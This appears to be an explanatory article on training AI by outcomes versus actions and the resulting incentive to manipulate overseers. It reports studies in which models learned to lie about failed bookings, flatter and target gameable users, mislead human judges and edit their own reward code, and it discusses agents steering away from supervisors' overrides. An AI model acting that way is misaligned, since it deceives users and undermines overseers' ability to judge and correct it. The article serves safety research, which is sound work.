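# Training AI on Outcomes or on Actions, and the Incentive to Manipulate Overseers

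## What does it mean to train an AI on outcomes or on actions?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers have used it to build programs that play Go and to turn language models into assistants. The scores can be based on the results the system eventually achieves or on a judgement of each action it takes. The difference matters for safety because the scores often come from people, directly or indirectly, and a system that acts in the world can influence people. Training that rewards good results may therefore also reward winning over whoever decides which results are good.

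Suppose an assistant writes a report for a town council on whether to repair or replace a bridge. It searches for sources, picks some for an appendix, drafts the text and submits it. The council's engineer could score the work once, based on whether the council adopted the report and whether the cost estimate proved accurate. Or she could score each step as the assistant takes it, before anyone knows the outcome.

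### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, set out the basic terms in a chapter called *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An agent (here, the assistant) interacts with an environment in discrete steps. At each step it faces a state, which for the assistant is the council's request plus everything it has found and written so far. It takes an action, such as a search or a paragraph. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the policy that training changes. An episode is one complete run, from request to delivered report. The return at step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the final step $T$:

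$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Many algorithms shrink distant rewards by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 39% as much as the next reward. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* recommends rewarding outcomes, so that the reward specifies what to achieve and leaves the method open. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and still lose the game, so the book recommends rewarding it only for winning. This is good advice for chess, because nobody disputes who won. The quality of a bridge report is harder to establish, so the engineer's verdict has to stand in for it. The book also places the calculation of reward outside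 the agent, where the agent can't change it at will, because the reward defines the task. That assumption seems doubtful when the reward comes from an engineer who reads what the assistant writes, since the writing may influence the verdict.

### Four choices behind two labels

"Outcome-based" and "action-based" each cover several decisions that a developer can make separately. The most obvious is what to give feedback on. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes an outcome reward model, which scores only a finished sequence, from a process reward model, which scores partial ones. On a maths problem, an outcome model checks the final answer, while a process model also checks the intermediate steps. Outcome scores are easy to obtain when a program can check the answer or run tests on code, and a process model is typically harder to train.

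DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, learned from final answers alone. For each problem, its training algorithm generated a group of answers and scored each one, then subtracted the group's average score and divided by the group's standard deviation. It applied the result to every token (word or word fragment) in the answer. If the council's assistant learned this way and one of eight draft reports scored above the average, training would make everything in that report more likely, including both the careful cost table and the misleading footnote.

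An overseer who scores an action can still consider its future consequences. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses "approval" for a score that includes an action's long-term consequences as the overseer foresees them. The engineer can approve of a tedious archive search because she expects it to help the project. But if she waits until the project ends and scores the search by its results, she is scoring outcomes, even if she calls the score "approval".

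A developer also chooses the optimisation horizon, meaning how many later steps' rewards count when training reinforces an action. Suppose the engineer scores two steps from 0 to 1. She first scores the choice of sources for the appendix, then the draft, which she checks against that appendix. A balanced appendix earns 0.9 but exposes weak points in the draft, which earns 0.6. A one-sided appendix, in which every document is real and relevant but the awkward ones are missing, earns 0.7, and the draft then sails through with 1.0. At the moment of choosing sources, the two returns are:

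- balanced appendix: $0.9 + 0.6\gamma$
- one-sided appendix: $0.7 + 1.0\gamma$

The one-sided appendix scores higher when $\gamma = 1$ (1.7 to 1.5), but the balanced one scores higher when $\gamma = 0$ (0.9 to 0.7). The ranking reverses at $\gamma = 0.5$.

The engineer in this example judges only actions, yet long-horizon training still rewards the assistant for choosing sources that weaken her later check. Step-by-step scores summed over an episode are not fully action-based, because the draft's score is one of the results of choosing the sources, and the sum reinforces the choice by that result. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to relying on step-level scores alone. Its experiments used identical step scores for two training methods. Ordinary training produced multi-step reward hacking (high reward through unwanted behaviour that needs at least two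 actions working together), while training with a one-step horizon did not.

With a short horizon, an assistant learns only from immediate reward, so it has no incentive to do dull groundwork unless the engineer's score for the groundwork already reflects its later use. The length of the horizon also depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues count a step as ending when the policy receives a reward, or a response from the environment that it could react to. When a language model answers a single question, training commonly treats the whole answer as one action. If the assistant wrote the appendix and the draft in one answer with a single score, a one-step horizon would cover both, and training could again reward it for making the appendix one-sided.

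An action may also affect its own feedback. Say the engineer enters her scores in a shared spreadsheet that the assistant can edit, and one available action adds half a point to whatever she enters next. Her score for that action is inflated even with $\gamma = 0$, because she enters it after the action has taken effect. Uesato and colleagues show that ordinary one-step training on approval maximises the approval plus any corruption that the action causes. Their remedy, decoupling, has the system carry out one action while the overseer scores another, sampled separately from the same policy. Training reinforces only the action that she scored. Tampering may still inflate a score, but the inflation is no longer credited to the action that caused it. This guarantee assumes that, in a given state, tampering shifts the scores of all the actions she might be asked about by the same amount.

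The last choice is how training handles overrides. Suppose the assistant tries to send its draft to the local newspaper, but a safety filter saves it to a folder instead, so the action taken differs from the one the policy chose. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses how common algorithms respond to such changes. Methods that judge a whole policy by the total reward that followed it create an incentive to avoid overrides that reduce reward, for instance by steering towards situations where the supervisor cannot see. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the best available action will follow, and it converges on the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. Both kinds of method learn from rewards many steps ahead, so the horizon alone does not determine how a system will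 respond to being overruled.

### Ought's spectrum

Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, did much to popularise the contrast with its 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought described an outcome-based system as one optimised end to end, with supervision of the final results, and a process-based system as one built on a breakdown of the task that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. It claimed little of this as new and credited the researchers Paul Christiano, who had proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014, and Jonathan Uesato.

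One example in the essay is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought gave two reasons for favoring process. First, long-range forecasting and policy advice offer little or no outcome data to train on, so systems for such tasks need another source of feedback. Second, as systems grow more capable, they will find ways to game whatever outcome measure they learn from.

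Ought described a spectrum from training on outcomes to training on actions, and expected most systems to fall somewhere in the middle. At one end, an AI business adviser learns from the returns on its decisions. At the other, it imitates decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor who has AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. In between, it follows the supervisor's judgement but uses predicted long-term metrics to choose among options that look equally good.

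Ought's "process-based" systems are built from parts whose roles people understand. Action-based training doesn't require this, since a developer can train a large, opaque network on judgements of its actions without understanding any of its parts. It therefore doesn't provide some of the benefits Ought hoped for, such as knowing what each component does. Ought's essay also acknowledged the pressure to optimise for outcomes. Once a team tracks an overall metric, it can nearly always improve that metric by tuning the parts to serve it, and the parts gradually lose their separate meaning. One commenter doubted that the people maintaining a process-based system would resist that pressure. Later reasoning models were trained on final answers, which suggests the doubt was reasonable.

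### Manipulation, persuasion and tampering

The assistant can honestly change the mind of the engineer who oversees it. If she doubts the corrosion figures and the assistant shows her the survey behind them, she raises its score for a good reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this rational persuasion. The persuader offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the other person is convinced only if the case survives scrutiny. The paper defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats deception, which plants a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out.

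It is possible to manipulate someone using only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The one-sided appendix works in much the same way. The paper characterises manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and describes difficulties with each. Intent is especially difficult because researchers have no agreed way to measure it in an AI system.

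For questions about training, a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent is more useful. A system manipulates its overseer when it raises its score by changing what the overseer believes, likes or does in a way that bypasses the overseer's judgement instead of informing it. Even under this definition, a confident tone in a summary could be either manipulation or legitimate influence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to separate the two. When the overseer is a program, there is no reasoning to bypass, and the nearest equivalent is an input that scores well because of a flaw in the program.

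The AI's effect on the overseer can also last beyond a single score. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns from the answers. Over time, it could shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy, or get the user into the habit of giving high ratings.

An assistant can interfere with the reward signal directly, without influencing the overseer's judgement, by opening the spreadsheet and changing 0.6 to 1.0. Researchers call this reward tampering, which means altering the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. Reward tampering overlaps with manipulation, because Carroll and colleagues include a kind called feedback tampering, in which a system manipulates a user into giving feedback that raises its reward without serving the user. The two still need different defences. A developer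 can block the assistant from editing the spreadsheet, but can't block the report from reaching the engineer, who has to read it to score it.

### Incentive, belief and goal

Sutton and Barto treat maximising total reward as the agent's goal. This convenient idealisation does not distinguish what a training method rewards from what the trained system represents and pursues.

An incentive is a property of the training method. Carroll and colleagues informally say that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour would increase reward during training. A more exact notion is the control incentive. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by influencing that variable. In a causal diagram, a path runs from the action through the variable to the reward. The engineer's later check of the draft is on such a path when $\gamma = 1$ but not when $\gamma = 0$,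 and anyone can work this out before training begins.

It is harder to predict what training will actually produce. A system with too little data or capacity may never discover the behaviour that its training would reward. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it learned to imitate, even if training never rewards them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that their method removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking, not that it guarantees a policy free of it.

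A belief is something the trained system represents as true, for example that the engineer checks drafts only against the appendix. The belief may be accurate and useful for honest work, and training with a short horizon does not particularly tend to remove it.

A goal is a result that the system steers towards as circumstances change. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an agent is, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently, which suggests a way to look for goals. Suppose the engineer announces that she will now check drafts against the council's own archive. An assistant that merely has a habit of compiling one-sided appendices will keep compiling them, although they no longer help. An assistant that pursues high scores, and believes the announcement, will drop the appendix and look for something that earns high scores even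 when she checks the archive. Before the announcement, the two could have behaved identically and earned identical rewards.

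## Why does training on outcomes reward manipulating the overseer?

Suppose the assistant now delivers its work on the bridge in two steps. It first sends the engineer a summary of the evidence, which she scores immediately. Later it submits the full report, which she gives a final rating out of 10. One survey casts doubt on the report's recommendation. The assistant can write an honest summary that mentions the survey or a slanted one that leaves it out, but the full report is the same either way.

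She finds the slanted summary a little short on detail, so she gives it 0.8, compared with 1 for the honest one. When the report arrives, an engineer who knows about the survey gives it a 5 because it doesn't address the survey, while an engineer who has never heard of the survey gives it a 9.

| Summary | Score now | Final rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Slanted | 0.8 | 9 | 9.8 |

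A typical training algorithm lets the assistant try both kinds of summary many times, adds up the reward that followed each, and compares the sum with the average. If the assistant starts out slanting half its summaries, the average total is 7.9. Slanted summaries come out 1.9 above it and honest ones 1.9 below, so training makes slanting more likely. In symbols, each trial changes the system by

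$$\Delta\theta \propto (G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the system, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$, $G$ is the return that followed and $b$ is the average return. The gradient term is the direction that makes the action more likely, and $G - b$ determines how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. The final rating arrives long after the summary, but it is part of $G$, so it strengthens or weakens the habit that produced the summary. Nothing in the formula depends on why the rating was high. A 9 for a better report and a 9 from a less informed reader have the same effect.

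With a one-step horizon, training adjusts the summary using only the first score. Honest summaries then score 0.1 above the average and slanted ones 0.1 below, so training makes honest summaries more common. This works only if the horizon is very short. With a discount rate $\gamma$, the return is $1 + 5\gamma$ for an honest summary and $0.8 + 9\gamma$ for a slanted one, so training favors slanted summaries as soon as $\gamma$ exceeds 0.05.

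The result also depends on the first scores. Suppose the engineer finds the awkward survey confusing and gives the honest summary only 0.7. The honest summary now scores lower than the slanted one both at first (0.7 against 0.8) and in total (5.7 against 9.8), so both kinds of training favor the slanted summary. A one-step horizon removes only the reward that arrives later, so it doesn't help if the slanted summary already scores higher when she first reads it.

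### Reading the incentive off a diagram

The effect is easy to trace in an example with two steps and one engineer. For larger systems, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proposes drawing the situation as a graph and using it to work out which parts of the situation an agent could gain from observing or controlling. In a causal influence diagram, a square node is a decision, a round node is a chance event or some other fact about the world, and a diamond is a reward. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means that one thing can affect another. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

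The bridge example needs one square, for the choice of summary. One arrow runs from it straight to a diamond, the first score. Another runs to a round node, the engineer's beliefs when she rates the report, and from there to a second diamond, the final rating. So the path of interest is

summary → engineer's later beliefs → final rating.

Outcome-based training counts both diamonds. With a one-step horizon, the diagram for this decision leaves out the second diamond, so her later beliefs no longer lead to any reward.

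There is no incentive without a path to a reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) stress in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, because an arrow only means that an effect is possible. For example, an engineer might ignore the summary.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a stricter notion, the instrumental control incentive, which takes the actual rewards into account. An agent has one over a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some action $a$ such that

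$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward, and $U_{X_a}$ is what the total would have been if $X had taken the value that action $a$ would have given it, while the agent still acted as it did. In the bridge example, the optimal policy under outcome-based training is to slant the summary, which scores 9.8. If the summary stayed slanted but the engineer had the beliefs she would have formed after an honest one, the total would fall to 0.8 + 5 = 5.8. The assistant therefore has a control incentive over her beliefs, worth 4 points. With a one-step horizon, the best policy is honesty, which scores 1, and replacing her later beliefs doesn't change that score.

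This definition replaced an earlier one. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that the older "intervention incentive" covered anything the agent would benefit from setting at will, even things it couldn't affect. For example, the assistant might get a better rating if the bridge had less rust, but no summary will remove the rust. The newer definition excludes such cases.

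The diagram also has to be right. *Agent Incentives* (2021) shows that two diagrams of the same situation can both be acceptable under a looser notion of causality but imply different control incentives. Only the fully causal diagram gets them right. A developer who left out the arrow from the summary to the engineer's beliefs would wrongly conclude that the assistant had nothing to gain from influencing her.

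A control incentive over the overseer's beliefs can lead to rational persuasion as well as deception, because both can raise the final rating by changing what the overseer believes. Training favors whichever earns more reward, which depends on how easily the overseer can tell the two apart.

### Reward tampering through the user

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish the reward a designer intends from the reward an agent observes. They write the observed reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the standard currently used to judge it. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$, where $\Theta_*$ is the user's real standard. An agent can raise its observed reward by improving the state, which is what the designer wants, or by changing the standard. When the standard comes from user feedback, Everitt and colleagues treat changing it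 as feedback tampering, whether the agent does so by acting on the user or on the user's data.

A small grid world illustrates this incentive. An agent collects rocks and diamonds for a user who may want either, both or neither. The agent can learn what the user wants by visiting an expert, who reports it correctly, or a fool, who is happy with anything. The agent's reward model treats either answer as correct. Suppose there is one rock and one diamond, and the user is equally likely to want or not want each. The user gains a point for a wanted item and loses one for an unwanted item. An agent that asks the expert and collects only what the user wants earns 1 point on average, and the user benefits by the same amount. An agent that asks the fool always collects both items and observes 2 points, but the user's average benefit is zero because the unwanted items cancel out the wanted ones.

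Other examples in the paper are closer to ordinary manipulation. A robot that can collect rocks more easily asks its user a question worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "rocks". A social network gradually changes a user's tastes until the user likes whatever it serves. Everitt and colleagues label the robot example hypothetical and the social network example "possibly real".

The argument assumes that the agent can affect the user or the user's feedback, and that the feedback affects the reward. A reward model that ignored its users would give the agent no reason to influence them, but it would also be useless for learning what they want. The agent must also be capable enough to find the manipulation, and the analysis leaves open, by design, how capable that is.

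A system that learns by trial and error has to produce the manipulation at least occasionally to discover it. If the assistant slants one summary in a hundred, the average total is about 6.04, and each slanted summary scores about 3.76 above that. Training will reinforce the slant strongly, but only when it appears. If the assistant never slants a summary, training has no slant to reinforce. An agent that plans with a learned model of its rewards may need less practice. Everitt and colleagues describe one that changes its reward by chance a couple of times, learns to predict the benefit, and from then on plans to get it.

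Finally, training reinforces manipulation only if it counts the reward that the manipulation brings. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines how this depends on the horizon. A shorter horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of influence, because the reward comes too late to count, and weakens it for others, because the agent has less time to make up for reward lost while laying the groundwork. But some incentives remain even with a horizon of one step, and earlier work cited in the paper suggests that a longer horizon can remove certain others.

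Everitt and colleagues also look for ways to keep a long horizon without the tampering. In one, the agent judges all future states by today's standard, so it maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, where $k$ is the present moment, instead of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Changing the user's mind then no longer makes future states look better. But if the agent takes into account that its later actions will follow whatever standard is in force at the time, it gains by keeping today's standard in place. In a version of the grid world where the expert and the fool chase the agent, such an agent initially runs away from both. An agent that ignores this effect when it plans has no reason to run, but it also has no reason to protect the user's ability to correct it.

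Another approach is to treat feedback as evidence about preferences that the agent can't change. If the agent knows that someone approves of everything, it learns nothing from that person's approval and so gains nothing by seeking it. But the designer has to specify in advance how feedback relates to what people really want, including after the agent has influenced them.

These proposals suggest that the problem comes from letting a judge whom the agent has already influenced decide how good the results are, rather than from the agent caring about distant results. An influenced judge is hard to avoid in the bridge example, because the engineer has to read the summary before she judges the report.

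### Language models trained on user feedback

The best-known test with language models, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers averaged the ratings within each conversation, took the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and trained the model on every reply in both groups. An early reply could therefore get credit for a later rating.

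Williams and colleagues built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening prompts in total. In one, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking or gambling. The simulation gives users who go ahead a good experience, which raises their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead. As in the bridge example, an early message changes the user, which affects a later rating. They concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well so reliably.

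In the other two settings, the model gave only a single reply. It learned to encourage users' self-destructive plans in a therapy-style chat and to agree with extreme opinions when answering political questions. A one-step horizon would have made no difference, because the flattery and the rating belonged to the same step. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and the models became no more harmful than with one or two steps. The study is therefore good evidence that optimising for user feedback can teach manipulation, but much weaker evidence that a long horizon makes it worse. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues test that more directly, because they changed only the horizon and kept the step scores fixed.

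Most worryingly, the models learned whom to target. In the therapy setting, only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In one variation, all users opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer from the conversation which users were gameable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. In another variation, the model learned to tell the two groups apart when the only clue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue.

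Williams and colleagues prefer the term "feedback gaming" to "feedback tampering" because their models mostly exploited users' existing weaknesses and did not change them in a lasting way. The distinction is fair, and it means the study doesn't test the slower kind of influence in the social network example.

Their users were simulated, but Meta has since tried something similar on real ones. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji. They then rewarded a new version of the chatbot for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, a small absolute rise from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.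 The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because users often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

This is clearly reward hacking, but it would be a stretch to call it manipulation, because a needless goodbye misleads nobody.

Training scored each reply separately, so the chatbot lost no reward by ending a conversation early. Training over a longer horizon might have discouraged this, since ending the chat gives up any hearts the chatbot could have earned later.

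Deception did increase in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote competing messages, an audience of 20 simulated people picked a favourite, and training reinforced the winner along with the reasoning that preceded it. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. With the more elaborate of two training methods, disinformation in the Qwen model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was the Llama model, whose rate on the same task fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while its posts became somewhat more popular, so winning an audience doesn't always take more deception. The study tested only single messages, so it shows the effect of rewarding a result without a long chain of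 actions.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested 11 models of different sizes in three of the settings from Williams and colleagues. Larger models learned to exploit gameable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72). Two medium-sized models without safety training did about as badly in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, so size alone does not explain why the larger models did better there.

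Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the protection to limited exploration. Their algorithm compares five replies to the same prompt, so if a model rarely produces harmful replies, there are few for training to reinforce. Williams and colleagues picked the best conversations out of 160, which gave a rare harmful reply more chance of being selected. This supports the assumption that a system has to happen to produce manipulation before training can reward it. Limited exploration is not a very reassuring safeguard, however, because the researchers couldn't reliably predict from a model's initial replies how badly it would behave after training.

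### Would a better overseer or a penalty be enough?

Making the engineer harder to fool is a solution where she can check the facts independently. If she looked up the surveys herself, she would give the report a 5 whichever summary she had read, so the honest summary would score 6 and the slanted one 5.8. But any slant that raised her final rating by more than 0.2 would still score higher than honesty, and training keeps selecting for such slants.

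She could also penalise slanted summaries when she catches them. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and she notices the missing survey one time in five. The expected total for leaving the survey out drops from 9.8 to 5.8, just below the 6 for an honest summary. But suppose the assistant tries mentioning the survey in a footnote that makes it sound out of date. This earns 0.9 now and 7 later, and she catches it only one time in twenty. Its expected total is 7.9 − 1 = 6.9, so training moves towards this subtler slant. If she also wrongly penalises one honest summary in twenty, the expected total for an honest summary falls to 5, and even leaving the survey out scores higher.

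Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they had another language model screen the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead. The screening model missed much of this steering, even though it could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding them was deceptive. Mixing in standard safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on safety benchmarks, which could give developers false confidence.

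Training a model not to cheat in mild ways doesn't necessarily remove the more serious cheating that has developed from them. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, starting with political flattery, then gave it its first chance to edit its own reward code. The model did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model that hadn't been trained on the cheating tasks never did in 100,000. Training the flattery away made the tampering much rarer but didn't eliminate it. The set-up was artificial, and the researchers told the model that it was in training, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

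*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports better results with penalties, which it adds as training uncovers new tricks. The method also appeared to work in simulated conversations of several turns, where the reward was the average score across the replies. Without it, the reward model remained easy to game, even when it saw the earlier replies. The tricks included asking several questions at once and offering the user a list of options, which a reader can spot in the text. The engineer's problem is harder, because a summary that leaves out a survey may look good to anyone who doesn't know the survey exists.

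## Can rating single actions also teach manipulation?

Rating single actions can also teach manipulation. A one-step horizon removes later rewards, but a summary can still mislead the engineer while she is scoring it. The extent of the problem depends on how well the overseer can judge an action by looking at it, and on whether carrying out the action can change the score.

### Approval-directed agents

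Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal, which also appeared as Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles), is about the purest version of action-based design. It has a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

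$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\text{Hugh's considered rating of } a]$$

Hugh can base his rating on everything he expects the action to lead to, but Arthur aims only for a high rating. In chess, an agent trying to win would play a winning move even if Hugh couldn't see the point of it, whereas Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano accepts the drawback that an action has to look good to both Hugh and Arthur, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions.

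He suggests several ways to reduce how much Hugh's judgment limits Arthur. Arthur mostly predicts Hugh's ratings without asking for them, so he can predict how Hugh would rate a decision after hours of thought, even if the real Hugh would have only seconds. He can also predict how Hugh would rate it with assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. Once one approval-directed agent works, it can help Hugh oversee a stronger one.

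In a post on Arbital, Christiano later grouped this design with two others as "act-based agents". The others are imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All three serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, without needing a full account of what the user ultimately wants.

He expected such agents to fail more gently than agents with goals. If Hugh is bored and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake, because Hugh would correct it. Act-based agents also don't need to understand people very well to avoid the worst actions. Even with a crude model of Hugh, an agent can predict that he would object to being killed and would be happy to be asked what to do.

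The ratings still need care, even when nobody is trying to fool anyone. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the choice that is actually better and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should make the ratings reflect the stakes. He could give 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and, say, 0.995 for staying put, in which case Arthur would stay put.

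### Winning approval by trickery

An agent that picks whatever Hugh would rate highest might pick something that fools Hugh. Christiano raises this objection himself in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. Once real people supply the ratings for training, the agent has an incentive to manipulate them. The incentive applies only to actions that a person reviews, and the manipulation would happen during the review, before anything happens in the world. But training would then favor actions that distort a reviewer's judgement as soon as the reviewer sees them. Christiano notes that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

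The danger grows with the number of actions the agent can search. Suppose one in a thousand possible summaries hits one of the engineer's blind spots and scores far more than it deserves. An assistant that considers ten summaries and submits the one she would rate highest will find such a summary about 1% of the time. If it considers 5,000, it will find one more than 99% of the time. Ryan Carey made a similar point in a comment on the Arbital post about act-based agents, writing that Christiano's argument for robustness seems sound for the kinds of actions people usually take, but that an agent optimising over all possible actions could still find catastrophic ones that nobody foresaw.

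Christiano reports a different worry from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the same discussion. An agent might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and conclude that its users would approve of something that kills them. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of human approval, and that a good predictor should at least notice its own uncertainty. His reply is reasonable for killing, but it doesn't help with trickery, because the agent would be correct to predict that Hugh would give the misleading summary a high rating.

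Christiano proposes to prevent trickery by applying approval to the agent's reasoning as well. Arthur would take each step of his reasoning because Hugh would approve of that step. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for wording that exploits his blind spots, so Arthur wouldn't run the search. This could work if Hugh can follow the reasoning, but he can misjudge a step of reasoning just as he can misjudge a summary. The proposal also differs greatly from the usual practice of rating only a language model's finished answers.

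### Hurried judges and wrong answers

Flattery is the simplest way for a single reply to win a rating it doesn't deserve. According to research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), human raters are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, and training on such preferences sometimes sacrifices truth for agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. Flattery doesn't require planning, because an agreeable reply can earn its rating immediately.

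In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a more worrying possibility, that training makes a model better at getting wrong answers past people who are trying to catch them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains the language model to score well with it. In this study, each answer was a single action with a single score, so the model had no later rating to prepare for.

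In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model based on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests available.

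Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and they earned more money for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
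|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the questions, the trained model invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively. It also argued more consistently for its wrong answers, whereas the earlier model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The programs became harder to read, and even faulty ones often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people much less often.

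The study now looks much less like ordinary RLHF than it did when later work, such as *The Policy Cliff* (2025), took it as a real-world demonstration of what RLHF can do. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages to about 480 tokens during training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. The language model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, which left little to reward except persuasive writing.

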